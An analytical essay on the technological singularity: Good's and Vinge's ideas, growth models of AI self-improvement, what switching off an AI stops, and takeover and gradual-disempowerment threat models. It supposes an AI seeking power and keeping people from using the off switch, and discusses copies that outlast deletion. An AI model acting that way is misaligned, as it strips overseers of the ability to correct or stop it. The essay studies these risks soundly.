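# The technological singularity, loss of human control, and the on/off switch as a means of controlling AI

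## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which people can no longer control or predict technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI). In the usual account, machines come to surpass people at intellectual work, including designing machines. Improvement then speeds up because machines do the designing, and people can no longer steer it or foresee the outcome.

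Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, has compared the position of people after the singularity to that of a chicken. A common reply is that people would stay in charge because they decide when machines are on or off. How good that reply is depends on what the singularity means and on what exactly there is to switch off.

The usual sequence combines four claims: machines surpass people, technological progress speeds up, the results become unpredictable, and people lose control. These can happen separately. Machines can surpass people in one field without the other changes following. A computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess players kept control of their own affairs. Technology could speed up while people still did all the inventing. A driver whose car is sliding on ice towards a wall has lost control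 of it, even though its path is predictable. An employer can't predict what a chemist will discover but can still dismiss her. So evidence that machines are getting cleverer, or that progress is getting faster, is not by itself evidence that people will lose control.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His account of the conversation does not mention machine intelligence. The line is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's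 own words.

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, but shrinks towards zero as x approaches zero from below. Ulam may have used the term only as a figure of speech. If he meant it technically, it suggests unpredictability more than speed.

The idea that machines might take over arose separately. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists under 1951 a remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. He wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one,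 and that an "explosion" would follow, with machines taking over every problem in science and technology. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and concluded that people should give them the aim of serving human beings.

The version that everyone quotes came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in a few short steps:

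1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step does not follow from the earlier ones alone. It also requires each improvement to make enough further improvement possible to keep the process going. Determining whether this would happen takes evidence about growth rates, not just definitions.

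Good inferred that people would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected that people would have to ask the machine how to control it, because it would be cleverer than any of them, rather than work this out for themselves. Control on his account therefore depends on the machine being disposed to cooperate, and one that wasn't could presumably give a false answer. Good still wanted the machine built, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

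Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biologists improving the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

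Vinge argued for a radical break by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, and for people the result would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, but thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

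Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity. Even if every government feared it, he argued, each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first. Competition would take away people's choice of whether to build the machines. This is a different kind of lost control, and it could begin before any machine was able to resist its makers.

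The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and made it much more optimistic. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil also quoted Good's passage, but stopped just before the words about docility. Vinge saw a runaway, but Kurzweil wrote, "We will gain power over our fates."

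### Three readings, and which of them involve losing control

By 2007 most discussions mixed these ideas together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). He distinguished accelerating change, a limit on prediction (which he called the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole), and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest core claim and a much stronger version.

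Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when inventions will arrive. Kurzweil, who held the strong version, said that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives his figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Counting each decade at its opening rate halves the total. Growth is finite under either count, as Kurzweil stressed. He illustrated the word "singularity" with the curve y = 1/x, which goes to infinity as x approaches zero, but he held that technological growth would only appear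 infinite to people today.

People would lose control only if change happened too fast for whoever was making the decisions, and Kurzweil argues that the decision-makers will speed up too. He expected people to merge with their machines, through implants and microscopic robots in the bloodstream, until the nonbiological part did most of their thinking. He conceded that unenhanced humans could not think fast enough to keep up, and wrote that superhuman intelligences would *appear* to them to be devoted servants. In a dialogue at the end of the chapter, a woman from 2004 hears how much the machines of 2048 will revere her, and replies that being a "revered pet" is not what she had in mind. So whether people lose control in Kurzweil's singularity depends on whether they have merged with machines. It also depends on timing, because if machines surpass people while brain implants are still crude,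 his reassurance would not hold even for those willing to merge.

Vinge understands the singularity as a limit on prediction. His core claim is that minds better than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything people have known. In the strong form of this claim, the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as intelligent as the machine to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov. To know where it will move, you must play chess at its level. But a much weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so someone who can't foresee the moves may still foresee the result.

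Unpredictability means a partial loss of control. People who cannot tell what an instruction will lead to cannot choose well between instructions, even if the machine obeys every one. Unpredictability alone does not reduce their power to stop the machine, however. An off switch is therefore appealing because it seems to let people control a machine without knowing what it will do, provided they recognise bad results in time to stop it.

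The third reading is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Yudkowsky, who shared this view with Good, compared the strong version to nuclear fission in a critical mass, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. An explosion would take people out of the design process and leave them facing a far more capable system, perhaps with little warning. But it would not determine that system's goals, and people might keep control throughout if the explosion began with Good's docile machine.

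Vinge treats the loss of human control as part of the singularity, Good treats it as conditional, and Kurzweil denies that it will happen to anyone willing to merge with machines. These readings cannot simply be combined. As MIRI's essay explains, the core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might make predictions about 2099 by extending today's curve for computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the claim that nobody can predict anything past that point and the claim that progress will then outpace the old curve.

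Like Vinge's, the definition at the start of this section includes escape from human control, so by definition people do not keep control after the singularity. It leaves open whether people could build a superintelligence and keep control of it. A defender of the off switch is best understood as claiming that they could.

Superintelligence here means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. Vinge distinguished two ways a system might do this. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. At a million times human speed, it would do nearly two years of thinking while an operator took one minute to decide whether to press a button. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce one human insight. He believed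 strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

### A condition of life

People sometimes call the singularity a paradigm, which is the set of assumptions within which people ordinarily think and act. The word implies a lasting change in everything they could take for granted. Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry, with the singularity opening the fifth, in which human and machine intelligence merge. Vinge wrote of a point where "a new reality rules" and of a Post-Human era beyond it. He did not think physical extinction was necessarily the most frightening form that era could take, and to suggest others he told his audience to think of the different ways people relate to animals. A farmed animal's trouble is likewise a lasting condition rather than a single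 event.

Recent usage also leans towards a gradual singularity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Both men have a commercial interest in the importance of AI, and presumably neither meant that the human era was already over. Still, if people enter the singularity by degrees, there may be no day on which switching AI off is obviously the right thing to do, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a switch.

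### What there is to switch off

A current AI system is built around a model, which is a file or set of files containing a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. These numbers determine how the system turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. They are set by training rather than chosen one by one by programmers. During training, computers feed the model huge amounts of text or practice tasks, score its outputs, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have scored better. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Engineers save the numbers at intervals, so they normally have many earlier versions as well as the finished one.

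A stored model does nothing until a computer runs it. It is also smaller than people tend to imagine. A model of one trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

To run the model, a computer loads the numbers into its chips' memory and does the arithmetic for a given input. A language model produces its answer this way, one small piece of text at a time. Running the model normally doesn't change the numbers, and whatever the system carries over from one task to the next is stored outside the model, in saved conversations and notes. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. It uses another program to call the model repeatedly, carry out the model's commands, such as opening a web page or running code, and feed the results back in. An agent that works all night is therefore a long series of short runs connected by ordinary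 software.

An AI model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it. A company can load the same file onto thousands of machines, each serving many users at once. The copies differ only in the input they get from users and other programs. No copy is meaningfully the original, and stopping one doesn't affect the others.

An off switch, in the broad sense, is any means people have of stopping a running AI system, such as a button, a command or cutting the power. Turning an AI system "off" can mean at least six different things, including two that act on the model rather than on a running copy.

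| What people switch off | What ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The answer or step in progress | Every other copy, any saved notes, the file |
| The agent program | The series of calls that kept a long task going | The model, and whatever the agent has already sent or started elsewhere |
| A company's whole service | All the copies that company runs | The file, and any copies in other hands |
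| The power to a building | All computing in that building | The files on its drives, and copies running in other places |
| Training | Further change to the numbers | Every version saved so far, ready to run |
| The file itself, by deleting it | Future runs from that file | Backups and any copies that nobody has found |

"On" is just as vague. A developer can train a model and never release it, run it for a single question on a machine with no outside connection, or leave it working unattended for a week with access to the internet and a bank account. The model is "on" in the last two cases, but it could do far more in the last one. Most forms of "off" are pauses, which anyone with the model's file and enough chips can reverse. Only deleting every copy is permanent, and that requires knowing where all the copies are.

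## How self-improving AI could outpace its makers

Good's intelligence explosion keeps going only if each improvement makes enough further improvement possible. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this condition into an explicit premise. With it in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than any person.
2. Designing machines takes intelligence, so this machine will be better at it than the people who built it.
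3. Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.
4. Nothing stops the machines from using this ability, and they are willing to use it.
5. So each machine will build a better one, until machines are far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers calls the claim about proportionate gains the "proportionality thesis" and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose the first such machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers. If every later machine also improves on its maker by 10%, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original makers. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than they were.

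Chalmers's own version has three stages: human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any person, then superintelligence, meaning a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects the first stage within centuries and each later stage within decades of the one before, unless something outside the process, such as a war or a ban, stops it. He argues that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution did so without foresight, which engineers have. He expects the second stage because people can usually improve a method such as machine learning once it works. The third stage depends on the proportionality thesis.

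Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, as long as having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. It does not need a single quantity called general intelligence. Programming skill might be one such ability, and an explosion in it would raise only the other abilities that tend to go with it. A system could become superhuman at writing AI software but stay mediocre at persuading people or planning a campaign, and its operators would have less to fear from it. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion matter, but he treats this as an open question.

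### How fast it could go

A simple growth equation shows how much depends on the size of the feedback:

dI/dt = k × I^p

Here I is the ability of AI systems to improve AI, on a scale where it starts at 1, and dI/dt is how fast that ability grows. The constant k sets the initial pace, and p sets how strongly gains feed back into further gains. At p = 1, doubling the systems' ability doubles the rate of improvement, in line with the proportionality thesis. At p = 0.5, doubling their ability raises the rate by only about 41%. At p = 1.5, it nearly triples the rate. With k at 0.5 a year, the equation gives these values for I:

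| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

When p = 1.5, the solution is 1/(1 − t/4)², where t is time in years, so it goes to infinity as t approaches four. When p = 1, growth is exponential, which is fast but remains finite at any given time.

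The three columns barely differ after one year, so no one could tell from early measurements which kind of growth is under way. They differ in how long each fourfold gain takes. At p = 0.5, the first takes four years and the second takes eight. At p = 1, each takes about 2.8 years. At p = 1.5, the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and the fourth three months.

No real quantity becomes infinite, and chips, energy and the speed of signals are all limited. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a large model still takes weeks or months. Growth that looks explosive tends to flatten out. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a famous 1960 model that projected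 an infinite world population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Finite growth could still leave people far behind. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits on intelligence, so an intelligence explosion could end well above the human level. The speed of growth also determines how long people have to react. Suppose a government needs a year to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. If it starts when AI systems have four times their original ability, then by the time it finishes they will have about five times their original ability at p = 0.5, 6.6 times at p = 1, and 16 times at p = 1.5. If it waits to start until they have 16 times their original ability, they will reach about 18 times at p = 0.5 and the physical limits at p = 1.5 by the time it finishes.

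Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that regulators, courts and democratic procedures could lag behind rapid progress, and that developers would have less time to put safeguards in place. People might know how to control each generation of AI but not have time to do it before the next one arrived.

### Why the loop might run down

Chalmers later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 commentators on his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad, also a philosopher, has since done so. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that it would then keep improving quickly.

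Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems themselves rather than any failing in the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

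Chalmers had tried to answer this objection with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad's reply is more convincing. He doubts that the difference was small, and he argues that a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns would stay high through a long series of improvements.

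However, a self-improvement loop would also increase the amount of research. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because the industry put in vastly more labour and money. An AI company could add researchers by running more copies of its model. Whether the loop speeds up then depends on whether this workforce grows quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

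Economists measure this with the return to research, which compares growth in the efficiency of AI software with growth in the effort to improve it. If AI systems did all the research, progress would accelerate if the return were above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. Geoffrey Hinton and 21 co-authors use higher estimates in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). According to Dong's Chinese news account, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, their central figures range from about 1.2 to 1.9 and come from historical data on three areas of AI research. These estimates are close enough to 1 that modest errors could change whether they imply acceleration, and they describe research that people mostly did themselves.

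Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips, and many might spend their time waiting for results. Some improvements in algorithms also seem to help mainly in larger models, which need more chips. More capable AI could earn the money to buy those chips, but people would still have to build the factories and power stations.

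One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Anthropic met a version of this problem as its AI system Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Unlike a shortage of chips, this limit could be removed by letting AI systems do the reviewing. That would speed up the self-improvement loop but remove a point at which people check what the AI systems are building.

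Thorstad's last objection is that growth in computing power does not bring equal growth in intelligence. Over fifty years, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This counts heavily against confident forecasts of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people. But linear gains were enough for chess programs to surpass every human player, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Machines might need to go only a little further than people to outpace them, so his case against an intelligence explosion does not rule that out.

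### Where the evidence stands

AI systems now do a substantial share of the work of building AI. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where "led" means it did the work with only high-level supervision from people. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact numbers warrant caution. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), a software developer, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from nearly nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August.

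Those figures measure how much of the work AI systems are doing, not how much faster AI is improving. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35% faster. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development due to AI. That is consistent with the figures, since people could still be doing the parts that take the longest.

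Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power for training. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold.

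On this basis, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. They call the calculation rough. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the present loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent gains may have been worth more than the early ones. An average below the threshold therefore does not rule out crossing it soon.

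A direct test of AI systems as researchers also found that their contribution was modest. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contributors made the training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took very roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, as The Decoder reported. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such systems to robots in an orchard that have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Newer systems may do better, but this result supports Thorstad's view of research more than Good's.

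Hinton's co-authors include fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group argues that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to Dong, they calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI took over all the research and returns stayed at their historical level.

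That calculation starts from full automation, which no company has achieved, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the present loop is too weak to sustain itself. The paper also describes an explosion as uncertain and says that limited hardware, work that resists automation, or diminishing returns could prevent it, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Several signatories work for companies that stand to gain from the idea that AI is about to transform everything, though they signed in a personal capacity.

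People may not be able to tell from the pace of progress when AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the process with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research, and gains build up from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, much as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. A government that waits for visible acceleration could therefore act too late, and one that treats all fast progress as an explosion could raise a false alarm.

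Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people or the machines themselves not to have one. People can slow the work down. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But the competition that Vinge described would work against a deliberate halt. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might block the development of such AI, they generally agreed that it would not, because of that competition.

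## What it is to lose control over one's own life

If competition would keep a country from blocking an AI that it had reason to fear, its people have already lost some control, even though no machine has disobeyed them. Saying how much they have lost requires a definition of control, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing on the subject never gives. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and to attain them reliably. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come from luck, such as a lottery win.

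This definition concerns what people can do rather than what they can command. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry.

They list four requirements for control. A woman who wants to keep her family housed, for example, must be able to choose that goal and to revise it if it proves impossible. She has to keep finding out how things stand, deciding what to do and doing it. She needs enough money and time to cope with obstacles such as a rent rise. And the organisations she relies on, such as her bank, must not be working against her goal.

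She can meet each requirement partly, so control comes in degrees. Her savings may cover a small rent rise but not a large one. She may control where she lives but not what work she does. Control also depends on whose goals we consider and at what level. A delivery company can reliably deliver its parcels without controlling how each driver steers.

A machine does not have to be very clever to reduce someone's control. Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch authorities used software to pick out benefit applicants at high risk of fraud. It discriminated against certain groups, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families. The software could not have outwitted anyone, but officials acted on its results. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. AI makes fake evidence easy to produce but not easy to check, so courts may receive more of it than they can examine, and they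 would then be less able to establish the facts.

### Control over a life, a future and a machine

"Losing control to AI" can mean that a person loses control over her own life, that humanity loses collective control over its future, or that an operator loses control over a machine. Any one of these losses can happen without the other two.

The Dutch families lost much of their control over their own lives, even though the authorities could have withdrawn the software at any time and humanity's future was not at stake.

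In 2022 Air Canada lost control over a machine when its chatbot offered a passenger a discount that company policy ruled out, but nobody involved lost control over their own life.

It is harder to picture humanity losing control over its future while individuals keep control over their own lives. Suppose that every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and stops when told to, and that people are prosperous and choose their own homes, friends and occupations. Competition between companies and between governments could still lead society somewhere hardly anyone wants to go, because any owner who switched off their system while others kept theirs running would lose out.

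An off switch protects people's lives and humanity's future only when the threat comes from a machine that someone is able and willing to stop.

### Losing control to a machine that seizes it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales sets out the usual argument that AI systems might take power for themselves. They may come to outnumber people, outperform them in many fields, and run much of the economy and the armed forces. Some will probably choose their actions by how well they serve a goal. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire them. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system's goals include respect for people.

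Bales does not find this conclusive. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. He also objects that an AI could gain power without people losing theirs. A system that made a fortune trading shares would be powerful, but its fortune alone would not stop anyone from voting or earning a living. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

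In an AI takeover, people would at least have an opponent, and stopping it would solve the problem. They might not be able to, though, because a system planning to seize power would have good reason to keep them from using the off switch first.

### Losing control by handing it over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any system seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and the paper gives two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. AI that did people's work better and more cheaply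 would remove that need, which would also make the institutions harder for people to steer.

The process could begin in the economy. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of national output and consumer spending is about 70%, so people account for most of both supply and demand. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them far faster than it can train staff. Companies therefore come under pressure to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI, and those that still have people check everything fall behind.

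This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that companies that keep human review make up half of an economy and grow by 5% a year, while the companies in the other half drop it and grow by 10%. After 30 years the careful companies will make up about 20% of the economy, and after 50 years about 9%. Workers who expect AI to take a job also stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

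People might still get richer as they lose control. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending fell from 70% to 14% of it, households would spend twice as much as before but direct a far smaller share of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

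People could also lose influence over their governments, even if elections continued. Governments have had reason to educate their citizens and listen to them because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would make it less dependent on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI's help to understand them. Albania has already appointed an AI chatbot, Diella, as a minister, at least on paper.

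The best evidence for the political step comes from states that depend on oil revenue. They don't need to tax their citizens, and they tend to be less answerable to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its workers and could not function without them, so it has not faced the full pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

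Culture would change too. Until now ideas could spread only through people, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can already write stories and songs and recommend them to people, and increasingly their output may go to other AI systems. A harmful idea could then survive without human believers. Many people may also come to prefer AI companions, which can offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another.

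Culture shapes what people want, so it affects their ability to set goals as well as to attain them. If AI systems adjusted a woman's wants to match whatever the systems could supply, she would always get what she wanted but would no longer be setting her own goals. It would be hard to say when this had happened, because every culture shapes its members' wants.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in one area would make the others worse, and that attempts to fix one area could do the same. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Every AI system could be following its instructions, so switching off any one of them would achieve little, and switching off all of them would mean losing the work they do.

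The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly resist. He argues that it includes the feedback that would speed the process up but omits the feedback that would slow it down. People's beliefs about a technology also affect what happens. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, people who expect AI to displace them may act long before it can. Jedlička thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. The local opposition to American data centres fits his view.

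His objection is a good one to the view that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to protect themselves through politics, and expect AI companies to spend some of their growing wealth on political influence to oppose them. Timing would matter a great deal, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People might lose their best means of stopping disempowerment before everyone could see it happening.

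The payments company Klarna gave two-thirds of its customer service chats to AI assistants and cut its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. It had reason to reverse course because the AI had not fully replaced its staff, and it was able to because there were still people to hire. Neither condition would hold late in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

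### A benevolent master

The danger discussed so far is that AI systems, or the institutions that run on them, might stop serving people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues that people would lose their freedom even if a superintelligence always treated them well. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, about what would happen once computers got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow asks whether being kept as pets would be lucky.

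Sparrow's argument uses the republican theory of freedom, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit. On this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account. This is true even if it never interferes. A slave whose master leaves him alone is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that could override people whenever it liked would dominate them even if it never did. Sparrow compares people in that position to the pets of kind owners.

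Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI, even if it interfered only for their own good, just as they are not free under a benevolent dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge it and, if they are not satisfied, stop it.

Perhaps people could make the decisions and leave the AI to carry them out. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but he points out that citizens can overthrow their government as a final check on its power. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people would have no such check on it.

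Finally, Sparrow argues that people would be at the AI's mercy even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only a design that made the AI incapable of wanting to harm people would preserve their freedom. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

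This last reply is the weakest. If nothing could ever lead the AI to want to harm people, it is unclear in what sense they are at its mercy, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But nobody can guarantee this about an AI today, and without that guarantee his argument is strong.

The argument assumes that no check on a superintelligence would hold. An off switch that people could actually use against it would be a check that holds. So the argument does not refute someone who relies on a switch, but it means that people's freedom would depend on the switch working against a system far more capable than they are.

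Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set their own goals and reliably attain them, which is not quite the same as freedom in this sense. Their definition does not require people to control the AI. A pet lacks this kind of control because its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Farmed chickens lack it too, and have no kind owner. A friendly superintelligence might let people decide such things for themselves. They would then have much more control over their lives than pets have, but only for as long as the AI allowed it.

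### Whether the loss could be acceptable

Some people who expect humanity to lose control think this need not be bad, provided it happens peacefully. They compare people today to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have kept power longer by blocking the industrial revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but many gained individually from industry, and power passed to people who had as much right to it. On this view, capable AI systems could have a claim to shape the future, much as children do, and insisting on human control would be mere loyalty to one's own species.

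The view is right that control is not always worth keeping. When a slaveholder loses control over his slaves, the world is better for it. But the comparison assumes that AI systems have interests that matter morally, as the peasants and factory workers plainly did, and nobody knows whether AI systems do. If they don't, people would be giving up their future for nobody's benefit. The aristocrats also still lived in societies that needed human workers and soldiers and so had reason to keep people fed and reasonably content. Under gradual disempowerment that reason would disappear, so people's lives could become intolerable even if the process began peacefully.

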